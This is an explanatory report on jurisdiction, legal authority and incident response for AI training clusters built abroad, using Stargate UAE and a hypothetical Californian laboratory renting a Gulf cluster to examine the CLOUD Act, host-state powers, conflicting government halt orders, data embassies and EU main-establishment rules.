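# Where AI decision-makers should sit when the computing is abroad: jurisdiction, legal authority and incident response

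## Who owns, runs and uses an AI cluster abroad

A training cluster is a large group of specialised chips, often many thousands, that work together on one AI model. Over weeks or months of training, the chips run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust its weights, the learned numbers inside it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The cluster also includes a building, transformers, a cooling plant, storage and the network that joins the chips. Software called the control plane starts, schedules, changes and stops the work. An engineer can use the control plane from another continent, but physical repairs, such as mending a burst pipe, need someone on site.

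AI companies now put part of this machinery outside their own country. According to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, the question is now which assets and kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions, and no longer whether the most advanced AI infrastructure should ever be abroad. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which itself builds data centres abroad, but the paper gives more space to the dangers than to the advantages. A company that has chosen a foreign site must then decide where the people who make decisions about the machines should sit.

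### The parties, and the case of Stargate UAE

An AI cluster abroad typically involves six roles, and one company or government may fill several of them. The chip owner holds title to the processors. The building owner owns the land and the data halls. The operator runs the data centre or its cloud service day to day. The tenant is the AI company that uses the computing capacity, whoever owns or operates it. The home state is the country where the tenant has its headquarters, and the host state is the country where the data centre stands.

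Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows how companies can divide these roles. According to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the announcement on the website of the UAE's president, G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, and the US cloud company Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply the chips, and Cisco the networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank was also a partner, with no stated task.

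G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study of four American AI deals in the Gulf, reports that G42 also owns and pays for the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A tenant at the site could therefore find it hard to tell whether a request from G42 is the company's own or the government's.

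The operator is harder to identify. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers". Chavez described an arrangement in which the Emirati side owns and operates the facilities and US firms run the AI systems inside them, with the details of who governs operations still pending in October 2025. Both accounts can be true, because "operate" can refer to running the power and cooling or to running the cloud service on the chips, and different companies can do each.

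OpenAI's home state is the United States, whose government decides which American chips may be exported. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for the UAE, except in dealings that involve only preapproved entities. An American operator gives Washington a second means of control over the site, so *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) recorded the operator's nationality in its review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants operators to secure data centres as "sovereign assets" and to extend that protection to "every vendor with remote access", according to Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*. A company needs remote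 access to direct a foreign cluster from home.

Epoch AI's entry of 18 November 2026 lists no working capacity yet. That may be out of date, since the group's latest satellite image is from November 2025, and in October 2026 El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts for December 2026, with as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a common yardstick) and a capital cost of $7.6 billion. By early 2028 it expects 1,000 megawatts, computing power equal to about 2.02 million H100s, and a cost of $37.9 billion. That would be eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, presumably because later chips do more with each watt. The cost is even less certain than the current capacity, since Reuters put the full gigawatt at $30 billion and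 Chavez estimated about $14.4 billion.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus planned for ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. After Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf, officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country, while the first phase goes ahead with some added protection, several people familiar with the matter told Reuters. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

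### Four decision functions

Engineering leadership, legal authority, incident response and export compliance at a cluster consist mainly of making decisions. The people responsible for these decision functions can in principle work anywhere with a secure connection, but each function has corresponding work that someone must do on site.

| Decision function | Decisions it takes | Related work on site |
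|---|---|---|
| Engineering leadership | What to train, on which data and with how many chips; when to change or abandon a run | Swapping dead processors and cables, keeping the cooling going |
| Legal authority | Who may sign for the company; whether to obey a government's order or contest it | Meeting the official at the door, taking delivery of papers |
| Incident response | Whether an alarm counts as an incident; when to stop the work, whom to tell and when to restart | Fighting a fire, cutting the power, keeping a damaged machine as evidence |
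| Export compliance | Who may use the chips and from which countries; whether a shipment or a customer needs a licence | Counting chips, checking serial numbers, showing an inspector round |

A halt order is an instruction from an authorised person or system to stop a model or a training job. Issuing one is part of incident response. Carrying it out may take only a few commands on the control plane or, if the control plane has failed, may require someone to switch off a breaker by hand.

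A company can keep all the decisions in the table's middle column in its home state without moving any technicians. The technician who replaces a processor in Abu Dhabi has no say in what the cluster trains. Deciding and acting are harder to separate in an emergency, when the person who smells smoke both decides to cut the power and cuts it.

### Authority, effective control, custody and accountability

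Putting a function in a particular office does not determine who can act at the cluster. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to make the cluster do something or stop doing it. Custody is physical possession of the machines and the building. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences.

Suppose an AI laboratory learns on a Saturday that one of its contractors, whom US rules bar from using advanced chips, is running a job on the laboratory's rented cluster. The laboratory has the authority to end the job under its contract, but the cloud company's administrators have effective control because only they hold the passwords needed to end it immediately. A local property company has custody because its guards keep the keys to the hall. A leasing firm owns the chips and holds the US export licence,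 so it has the accountability and must explain the contractor's use of the chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers chip export controls within the US Commerce Department. If the administrators do not answer the phone, the job keeps running despite the laboratory's authority to end it, and the leasing firm must answer for a delay it could not have prevented.

A company that owns its building and chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models at home holds nearly all four, and seldom needs to distinguish between them. When more companies or countries are involved, the four may be split among them.

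Physical custody gives a crude form of effective control. The property company in the example cannot log in and alter a training run, but it can switch off the electricity or refuse a technician entry. Chavez saw the same weakness in the Gulf deals, where US firms often hold the cloud software and local companies hold the buildings. He warned that unless the legal terms are clear, the host state's sovereignty over the physical assets may eventually override American influence.

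### Why computing goes abroad

Most explanations for building AI clusters abroad include electricity. A large site draws gigawatts of power, and Brookings noted that securing power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. But the same paper ranks the country among the fastest in the world at getting power to new sites, so a slow grid cannot be the whole reason. Power is also limited in the Gulf. At full capacity, the planned Abu Dhabi campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

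Permits and local residents' views may now matter more. American developers face environmental reviews, shortages of construction workers and growing opposition from voters. In an Associated Press poll carried by WFTV, about three-quarters of voters in the November 2026 elections opposed a new data centre in their community. Voters also favoured limits in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). There are now more than 500 moratoriums on data centres across the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. Several foreign governments, by contrast, offer quick permits and subsidies.

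AI developers also need more capital than most investors can supply, and Gulf states have sovereign wealth to invest. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI. The cluster in Abu Dhabi is part of a wider bargain that also involves investment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the cluster is paired with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. Reuters reported that the UAE gave this investment and a promise to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips.

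The last reason is to be near users. The Commerce Department estimates that almost half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Some governments also require their citizens' data to stay inside the country, which a company can hardly ensure without computers there.

Distance matters much more for inference, the computing that answers users' questions, than for training. It delays every reply while a user waits, and long-haul traffic costs money. No customer is waiting during a training run. The chips constantly exchange data, so they usually have to be close together, but the cluster can be far from the people who monitor it. Brookings accordingly treats training as far less dependent on location. A developer can train wherever power is cheap and permits come quickly, but its serving capacity has to be near its customers.

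Training can easily be done abroad, but the work itself doesn't require it, and a training cluster concentrates the data, the software and the weights of an unreleased model in one place. Stargate UAE's partners advertised it for low-latency inference. But the same chips can generally do both training and inference, so a site that opens to serve users may later train models.

### The threat of 20 November 2026

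The White House pushed in the opposite direction. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that he would not allow US companies to build data centres in other countries, then almost immediately said that they could, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He said that China would otherwise "take all of them", and that his administration would stop a project in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not name the company. Google had announced €13 billion of investment in Finnish data centres in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

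Trump gave no rate, starting date or legal basis, and said he had not yet told his own staff. IBTimes UK noted that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, where Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and that relying on existing presidential powers would raise questions about their scope. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but Stan found no policy among that day's releases. A week later, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still thought it unclear how the comments might translate into policy (*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

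For now, the tax is a threat and a source of uncertainty. It also fits awkwardly with Stargate UAE, whose campus Trump himself helped to unveil in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 is building that campus, and a tax on American companies that "build" abroad might not apply to one that only rents. Trump did not make this clear. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, called the unpredictability of US policy a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity" for the Gulf. If the tax became law and exempted companies that only rent, it could encourage more sites where a local company owns everything and the American company is a tenant.

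### A laboratory in California, a cluster in the Gulf

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory headquartered in California rents a cluster in a Gulf state to train its next model. A local company owns the building and supplies the power, cooling and guards. A US cloud company owns the chips and runs the cloud service, including its control plane. The laboratory is the tenant, the cloud company is the operator, and the United States is the home state of both.

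Much of this arrangement already exists, but the Californian tenant and its training run are invented. Chavez reported that Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside data centres that G42 owns and operates in the UAE, and that the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility there in September 2024.

The laboratory proposes to keep all four decision functions at home. Its chief engineers in California choose what the cluster trains and when to change plans. Its lawyers, in the same building, sign the contracts and decide how to answer an order from either government. A duty officer there judges whether an alarm is an incident and gives any halt order, which the cloud company's administrators carry out. A compliance team approves each user and checks the licence for each new shipment of chips. In the Gulf, technicians from the cloud company and the local company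 repair, count and guard the machines, on written instructions. They may cut the power to save a life, but for anything else they must call California, which is ten to twelve hours behind.

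## Which states can give orders to an offshore cluster

The Californian laboratory wants to keep all its decisions at home, but governments can also make decisions about the cluster. Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, a report by European and Chinese lawyers (Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), divides it into prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make binding rules, and enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel people to obey them through police, prosecutors and courts. American lawyers often treat the power to bring someone before a court as a separate category.

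A state's laws can apply in places where its police have no authority. Congress can pass a law about what an American company does in Abu Dhabi, for example, but the FBI can't raid a data hall there without the UAE's consent.

### Grounds for making rules

A state needs some connection to whatever it regulates. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 1987 summary of the law, lists several kinds of connection, and four of them matter for data centres.

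The territorial principle covers conduct, people and property inside a state's borders, as well as conduct that only begins or ends there. If an engineer in California types a command that wipes a disk in a Gulf state, both countries can claim jurisdiction because the act begins in one and ends in the other.

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. States disagree about what determines a company's nationality, and some laws base it on where the company makes its decisions. Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries that their nationals control, a practice van Benthem and colleagues describe as controversial.

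The effects principle applies to conduct that takes place entirely abroad but has substantial effects at home. It is well established in competition law but disputed elsewhere, partly because nobody has settled how large an effect must be and because almost anything online can be said to affect almost everything else.

The protective principle lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its vital interests, such as national security. China relies on it in its cybersecurity law, which makes foreigners liable for serious damage to the country's critical information infrastructure.

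Several states could therefore claim jurisdiction over the laboratory's cluster at once. The Gulf state could claim it because the cluster is on its territory, and the United States could because the laboratory and the cloud company are both American. If someone used the cluster to attack a third country's power grid, that country could invoke the protective principle. Van Benthem and colleagues found no rule of customary international law that ranks such claims. States could weigh their interests case by case, agree on a hierarchy or negotiate treaties. But weighing interests case by case leaves each state to judge its own claim, and it would be hard to draw up a hierarchy that isn't arbitrary.

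States are much more restricted in enforcing rules abroad than in making them. In 1927, in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Lawyers have since narrowed what the court said about making rules, but the limit on enforcement still holds. Only the Gulf state can send police to the data hall and seize the chips, so the United States would have to ask it to do so.

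A state can still enforce its rules against whatever part of a company is in its territory. US courts can fine the Californian laboratory or jail an executive for contempt. Investigators often obtain foreign data the same way, by pressuring a local company that controls it. The location of the people who can operate the cluster therefore determines which government can coerce them. If a laboratory keeps its decision-makers at home, its home state's courts can reach them but the host's police cannot.

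### How often the operator is American

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues tried to measure how much of the world's computing a government could reach through the companies that operate it. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about data centres, supercomputers and sovereign clouds for each of 193 countries. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, and recorded 26 variables for each project. They used a script to extract further details from the web pages they had found, and checked its results by hand.

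The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre's operations or provided its cloud service. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment to estimate computing capacity. This is a rough measure because large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary between countries. Investment figures were also unavailable for many projects.

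| Operator, according to Richardson and colleagues | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host state (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

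US companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, so their projects tended to be the expensive ones. The largest uncertainty is in the bottom row, which covers the more than half of projects for which the researchers could not identify an operator. Many of these may still have been at the planning stage. The US share of investment would stay at 48% if none of their operators were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. The true figure for these projects is presumably in between, but the sample is skewed because some governments, particularly China's, disclose little about their computing.

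The researchers also estimated the US government's reach worldwide. They took an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is inside the United States, and added 48% of the remaining 46%. The result is about 76%, or 80% for AI data centres. They call this an initial estimate, and it combines a share of capacity with a share of investment. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals of May 2025, so the 775 projects do not include Stargate UAE.

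These percentages measure possible legal claims, which Richardson and colleagues distinguish from control. A government with a legal hold over an operator has someone to give orders to and someone to punish, but the operator may not be able to carry the orders out. The study's list of American operators includes Amazon's cloud business, which can stop a customer's job with a software command, and Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. Under a US order, Equinix might turn off the electricity at a site, but it could not change what the chips were training.

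### The CLOUD Act

The best-known American power over data held abroad comes from the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which worries many European customers of American cloud companies. The act grew out of a dispute over a warrant that US investigators obtained in December 2013 for the Microsoft email account of a suspect in a drugs case. Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland and contested the warrant, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in July 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

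An order under the Act goes to a provider of communication services or of remote computing services, meaning computer storage or processing sold to the public. A foreign provider can also fall under US jurisdiction if it has sufficient contacts with the country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's white paper on the Act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). To read the contents of a customer's files, investigators normally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a specific crime. In the hypothetical case, the cloud company clearly qualifies as a provider. The local company that owns the building probably doesn't, because it doesn't store the laboratory's data and presumably doesn't do business in the United States.

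The provider must then preserve, back up or disclose any of the customer's data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). The Act doesn't define that phrase. In *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) looked at how courts had interpreted it in other areas of law. They distinguished legal control, such as a right to obtain the data, from day-to-day control, such as handling it in the ordinary course of business. Complete control of either kind would probably be enough for a court to order disclosure, and a mixture of the two might be. Courts also tend to demand more from a company that is a party to the case than from an outsider that holds the records.

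American courts applied this idea before cloud computing existed. In the early 1980s, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. Another grand jury subpoenaed the New York subsidiary of Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trader, for the parent company's records. The courts upheld both demands, and in the Marc Rich case the court said explicitly that the test was control, not location. An American cloud company whose administrators can open files in the Gulf from the United States would find it hard to argue that it did not control them.

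If the laboratory alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can produce only encrypted files, and the Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data. Investigators would probably start with the laboratory anyway, because the U.S. Department of Justice advises prosecutors to request a business's data from the business itself where that is practical and would not compromise the investigation.

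A provider may be able to challenge an order if disclosure would break a foreign law. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* gives it 14 days to ask a court to cancel or modify the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. The court weighs factors that include both governments' interests, the penalties the provider would face, the customer's ties to the United States and the importance of the evidence. It may cancel or modify the order only if it finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is neither a United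 States person nor a U.S. resident, and that the interests of justice require the change.

The cloud company in the hypothetical case could not use this procedure to protect the laboratory's files, because the laboratory is American. If the customer were foreign but the host state had no agreement with the United States, the company would have to rely on comity, the respect courts show for other countries' laws. Comity may not help much. In the Bank of Nova Scotia case, the appeals court weighed American interests against the Cayman Islands' bank secrecy law and sided with the investigators. Foreign governments object strongly to such subpoenas, so federal prosecutors need written approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before issuing one.

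All the Act's powers concern data. A warrant could in principle cover model weights stored on the cloud company's disks if they were evidence of a crime. Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90. But the Act doesn't allow officials to order a company to start, change or stop a training run. The US government would need another legal basis for that, such as the conditions of a chip licence.

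Other countries have similar powers. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties, requires each party to be able to compel companies on its territory to produce data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. Hemmings and colleagues report that Belgian courts ordered Yahoo! and Skype to produce evidence they held outside Belgium. A third country might therefore demand the laboratory's data from the cloud company, even if the company has only an office there.

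### What the host state can do on site

The host state can act directly, because the machines are on its territory. Its powers depend on national law, but the exemptions Luxembourg granted in 2017, when it agreed to host a data centre for the Estonian government, give a good idea of what they usually include. The agreement, attached to the bill to approve it (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi*, 2017), makes Estonia's rooms "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution" and protects Estonia's communications from censorship and restriction. A private tenant would not normally have any of these exemptions.

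In a search, officers enter the building and examine or copy what they find. In an attachment, a court seizes property to secure a claim, and in an execution, it uses that property to satisfy a judgment. An ordinary commercial dispute could lead to either. For instance, a local contractor could sue the cloud company over an unpaid bill, and a court could seize the company's chips. In a requisition, the government takes over property for its own use, typically in a war or an emergency. In an interception, it taps the cables that carry commands from California, and a government that controls those cables can usually block the commands too.

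These powers don't all give the host state effective control. Officers who copy an encrypted disk may be unable to read it. If they tap an encrypted connection, they learn when the laboratory communicates with the machines and roughly how much, but not what it sends. A government that requisitions the hall gets the chips, but it can't simply take over the service without the passwords to the control plane. It might eventually install its own software, though it would need engineers who could run the cluster and, in time, spare parts from abroad.

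A government could act more quickly by ordering someone with the password to log in. Brookings warned that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter operations, and even close allies don't always share American interests. Under the Californian laboratory's plan, the technicians in the Gulf have only written instructions. If they also have no passwords, arresting them would give the police little control over the software, though the police could still tell them to unplug the computers.

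### When the two governments disagree

Suppose the Gulf state helped finance the laboratory's training run in return for early use of the model. Halfway through, US officials conclude that the model is dangerously good at hacking and order a halt to the run, on a legal basis other than the CLOUD Act. The Gulf state orders that it continue.

The US government can deliver its order to the laboratory and the cloud company at their American offices and ask a court to punish them if they refuse. The laboratory's duty officer gives the halt order, and the cloud company's administrators carry it out. If these staff are in the United States and their connection to the cluster works, the run could end within minutes, without any American official entering the Gulf.

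The Gulf state can order the local company to keep the power and cooling on. It can seize the cloud company's property and threaten its local staff with arrest. But to restart a training run, someone would also need access to the control plane, the training software and a recent checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the other information needed to resume.

The host would do better to cut the connection to California before the halt order arrives. The job might then continue for a while if the control plane's servers are in the building. But in a cluster with many thousands of chips, something will soon fail, and someone will have to restart the work. If the cloud company had stationed administrators in the Gulf to speed up repairs, the police could try to force them to keep the run going. If all the administrators were in the United States, the run would probably end at the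 first failure that the software couldn't handle by itself.

If the orders are reversed, so that the Gulf state wants the run to stop and Washington wants it to continue, the local company switches off the power and the Americans can do nothing about it from a distance. Such disputes favour the government that wants the cluster stopped, because either government can usually stop it, but neither can easily keep it running for long without the other's cooperation.

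The cloud company is in the worst position, because it has staff and property in both countries and will break one government's order whatever it does. The laboratory has less to lose in the Gulf, mainly the training run, its prepaid rent and any copies of its weights on the disks there. The local company has little reason to fear a US court unless it does business in America, though it may want more American chips.

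International law offers the companies little help. In the Bank of Nova Scotia case, the appeals court used an earlier Restatement's list of factors for cases in which two states give one person inconsistent orders. The factors include each state's vital interests, the hardship to the person, where the conduct would take place, the person's nationality and whether enforcement is likely to work. In the hypothetical case, nationality and the likelihood of successful enforcement favour the United States, while the location of the machines and the danger to the cloud company's staff there favour the Gulf state. Both governments would say that their vital interests were at stake.

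It is also doubtful whether states have to weigh these factors. The 1987 Restatement treated reasonableness as a limit that international law places on a state's power to make rules. The 2018 edition treats it only as a principle for interpreting American statutes, according to Ryngaert's *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (2021). Ryngaert agrees that too few states balance interests this way for it to be a customary rule, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still require some restraint. Even if that is right, neither government has to submit the dispute to a neutral court unless it has agreed to.

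The two governments could disagree about whether the American order is lawful. Van Benthem and colleagues note that an order to a particular company may count as enforcement, and a state generally needs consent to enforce its law abroad. The United States would reply that it was giving orders to American companies in America, but the Gulf state could answer that the order took effect in a data hall on its territory.

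### Data embassies and other agreements

Governments can try to prevent such conflicts by agreeing in advance whose law applies, as with a data embassy, which is a data centre in one country that operates at least partly under the legal protection or law of another. Estonia's site in Luxembourg was the first, and Monaco opened one there in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

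Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's rooms without permission. They may presume permission only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and the stored data have the status of Estonian state archives. Luxembourg must also give the premises the same protection it gives its own.

The protection has limits. According to the notes to the Chambre des Députés bill, the site is not legally an embassy and the agreement gives no immunity to any individual. The technicians who work there could therefore be arrested like anyone else. Estonia must not use the premises for purposes incompatible with the agreement, and either country can end it with 24 months' notice. Above all, the agreement protects a foreign government's own data and equipment, which is very different from protecting a cluster on which a private company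 trains a commercial model.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create three types of hub but would not regulate AI itself. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes data embassies under the draft as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data, applications and infrastructure under a foreign country's laws. Foreign technology companies as well as governments could benefit, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. The draft had not become law by spring 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

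Under the narrower CLOUD Act agreements, each government removes legal barriers that would stop providers from answering the other's orders for data in investigations of serious crime. The agreements don't oblige a provider to comply or settle who may order a cluster to stop, and foreign governments may not use them to target Americans or people in the United States.

A broader treaty could settle that question, for example by giving the home state the sole right to order a halt and forbidding the host to cut the connection. The treaty would make interference by the host unlawful, but the host would still control the police, the cables and the power supply. Brookings noted that no agreement with the host can guarantee the machines' physical safety, and a company that has spent billions on a site can't easily leave if the host breaks its promises. Enforcement could also be so slow that a training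 run would be over before arbitrators met. Under the Luxembourg agreement, disputes that the two governments can't settle go to three arbitrators, and the governments have two months to appoint the first two.

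## Legal authority inside the company

When a government serves an order on an AI company, someone must have the right to decide whether the company obeys, contests or ignores it. The Californian laboratory wants its lawyers in California to make that decision. Their power to do so depends on which company the order names and who may represent that company.

### Who can bind a company

A company acts only through people, so the law determines whose acts count as the company's. The details differ between countries, but the board of directors usually has the widest powers and delegates daily business to officers. A chief executive can normally sign a maintenance contract alone but would need the board's approval to sell the company's largest data centre. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, often decides how to answer a subpoena, but that power comes from the board or the chief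 executive, not from being a lawyer.

The directors of a local subsidiary can bind only the subsidiary. They owe their duties to that company, under the law of the country where it is incorporated. The parent can usually dismiss them, but it can't lawfully tell them to break that law. Contractors have even less authority, so a technician who replaces processors on written instructions can't agree on the laboratory's behalf to let the police copy a disk.

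Outsiders can't see those instructions, so courts also recognise apparent authority, which means a company must honour a deal if its own conduct led the other side to believe that the person making it had the power to. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, an English case of 1964, a board let one director act as managing director without appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay them. If the laboratory lets its site manager in the Gulf settle every repair contract, it may have trouble disowning the next one. EU company law generally stops a company from relying on internal limits to its directors' powers against outsiders, even if it has published those limits.

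### Branch, subsidiary or lease

A branch is an office of the company itself, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. A company that leases computing capacity from an operator needs neither.

| Arrangement | Who receives the host state's order | Who may lawfully refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | The branch manager, for the whole company | Nobody in the company, unless a local court sets the order aside |
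| Subsidiary | The subsidiary's directors | The subsidiary must obey or go to court; the parent may be free to refuse if the order doesn't bind it |
| Lease of capacity | The operator or the owner of the building | The operator must obey or go to court; the tenant may be free to refuse if the order doesn't bind it |

Suppose the Gulf police order the laboratory to hand over a checkpoint of its model, and the encryption keys are in California. If the laboratory had a branch in the Gulf, the order would bind the whole company, including the people who have the keys. If it had a subsidiary there, the subsidiary's directors could truthfully say they had no keys, although a court might ask whether they could get them from the parent. If it leased computing from a cloud company, that company would hand over encrypted files. If the police then wrote to California for the keys, the laboratory could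 refuse without breaking American law, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. The Gulf state might still consider the refusal illegal, because the files are on its territory.

A lease protects the laboratory, but the cloud company's lawyers then decide whether to fight an order from the host state. The laboratory may hear of the order late or, if it is secret, never. The contract can require the cloud company to notify the laboratory and to contest doubtful orders. A clause requiring the company to disobey would be pointless, because no court in the host state is likely to enforce it.

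The cloud company has staff and chips in the Gulf, so it presumably needs a branch or a subsidiary there. The laboratory's protection therefore depends partly on which of the two the cloud company chose.

### The main establishment in EU law

Some laws apply differently depending on where a company actually makes its decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses this to choose a regulator. Under its "one-stop shop", a controller, meaning a company that decides why and how to use personal data, can deal with one lead regulator for the whole EU if it has a "main establishment" there. Article 4(16), which the law firm Hunton quotes, defines the main establishment as the company's central administration in the EU, unless a different EU office decides why and how the company uses the data and can have those decisions carried out.

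A company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about data processing and has the power to have them carried out. The EU's privacy regulators jointly took this position in the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), after the French regulator asked in October 2023 about offices that decide nothing about the data. The company must prove that its office meets both conditions. It can offer its records of data processing or its privacy policy as evidence, but regulators may examine the facts and disagree.

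The Board relied partly on the drafting history. The European Commission's first draft treated even companies that took no such decisions in the EU as having a main establishment there, and legislators removed that passage. The Board also reasoned that a lead regulator should be close to the office that can change what the company does, so that the regulator can send its decision directly to that office.

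Under the opinion, if the Californian laboratory had offices in several EU countries but took every decision about Europeans' data in California, it would have no main establishment, and each national regulator could act against it separately. The opinion doesn't cover companies with a single EU office, which may still qualify for the one-stop shop.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, has a different test for cloud and data centre companies. Under Article 26, a company's main establishment is in the member state where it predominantly takes its decisions on cyber-risk measures (EUR-Lex, 2022). If that state is unclear, or if the company takes those decisions outside the EU, the main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that is also unclear, it is where the company has the EU office with the most employees. According to a recital in the same text, neither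 the location of the machines nor the choice between a branch and a subsidiary is decisive. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, expects regulators to look for substantive control over governance and operations, not just a registered office.

An American cloud company might make its security decisions in Seattle, run its European security team from Dublin and have machines in Finland. NIS2 would place it under Irish jurisdiction, and the Irish regulator could ask its Finnish counterpart to inspect the site. If the company also made its decisions about personal data in Seattle, it would have no main establishment under the GDPR.

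Both tests remain in force while the EU revises the two laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The changes include revisions to the rules on pseudonymised data and the deadline for reporting breaches. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission has also proposed amending NIS2, partly to make compliance easier for multinational companies, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*.

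### Effective management and permanent establishment

Tax authorities have long had to work out where companies make their decisions. A company's place of effective management is where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions for the business as a whole. Until 2017, the OECD's model tax treaty used this test to settle where a company was resident when two countries both claimed it as a tax resident. Under the current version, the two countries' tax authorities weigh it as one of several factors.

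American law determines a company's tax residence by its place of incorporation, so a laboratory incorporated in the United States would remain an American taxpayer wherever its board met. Some other countries, including the UAE, also treat a foreign company as resident if its effective management is there. Moving the laboratory's top executives to the Gulf could therefore give it a second tax residence.

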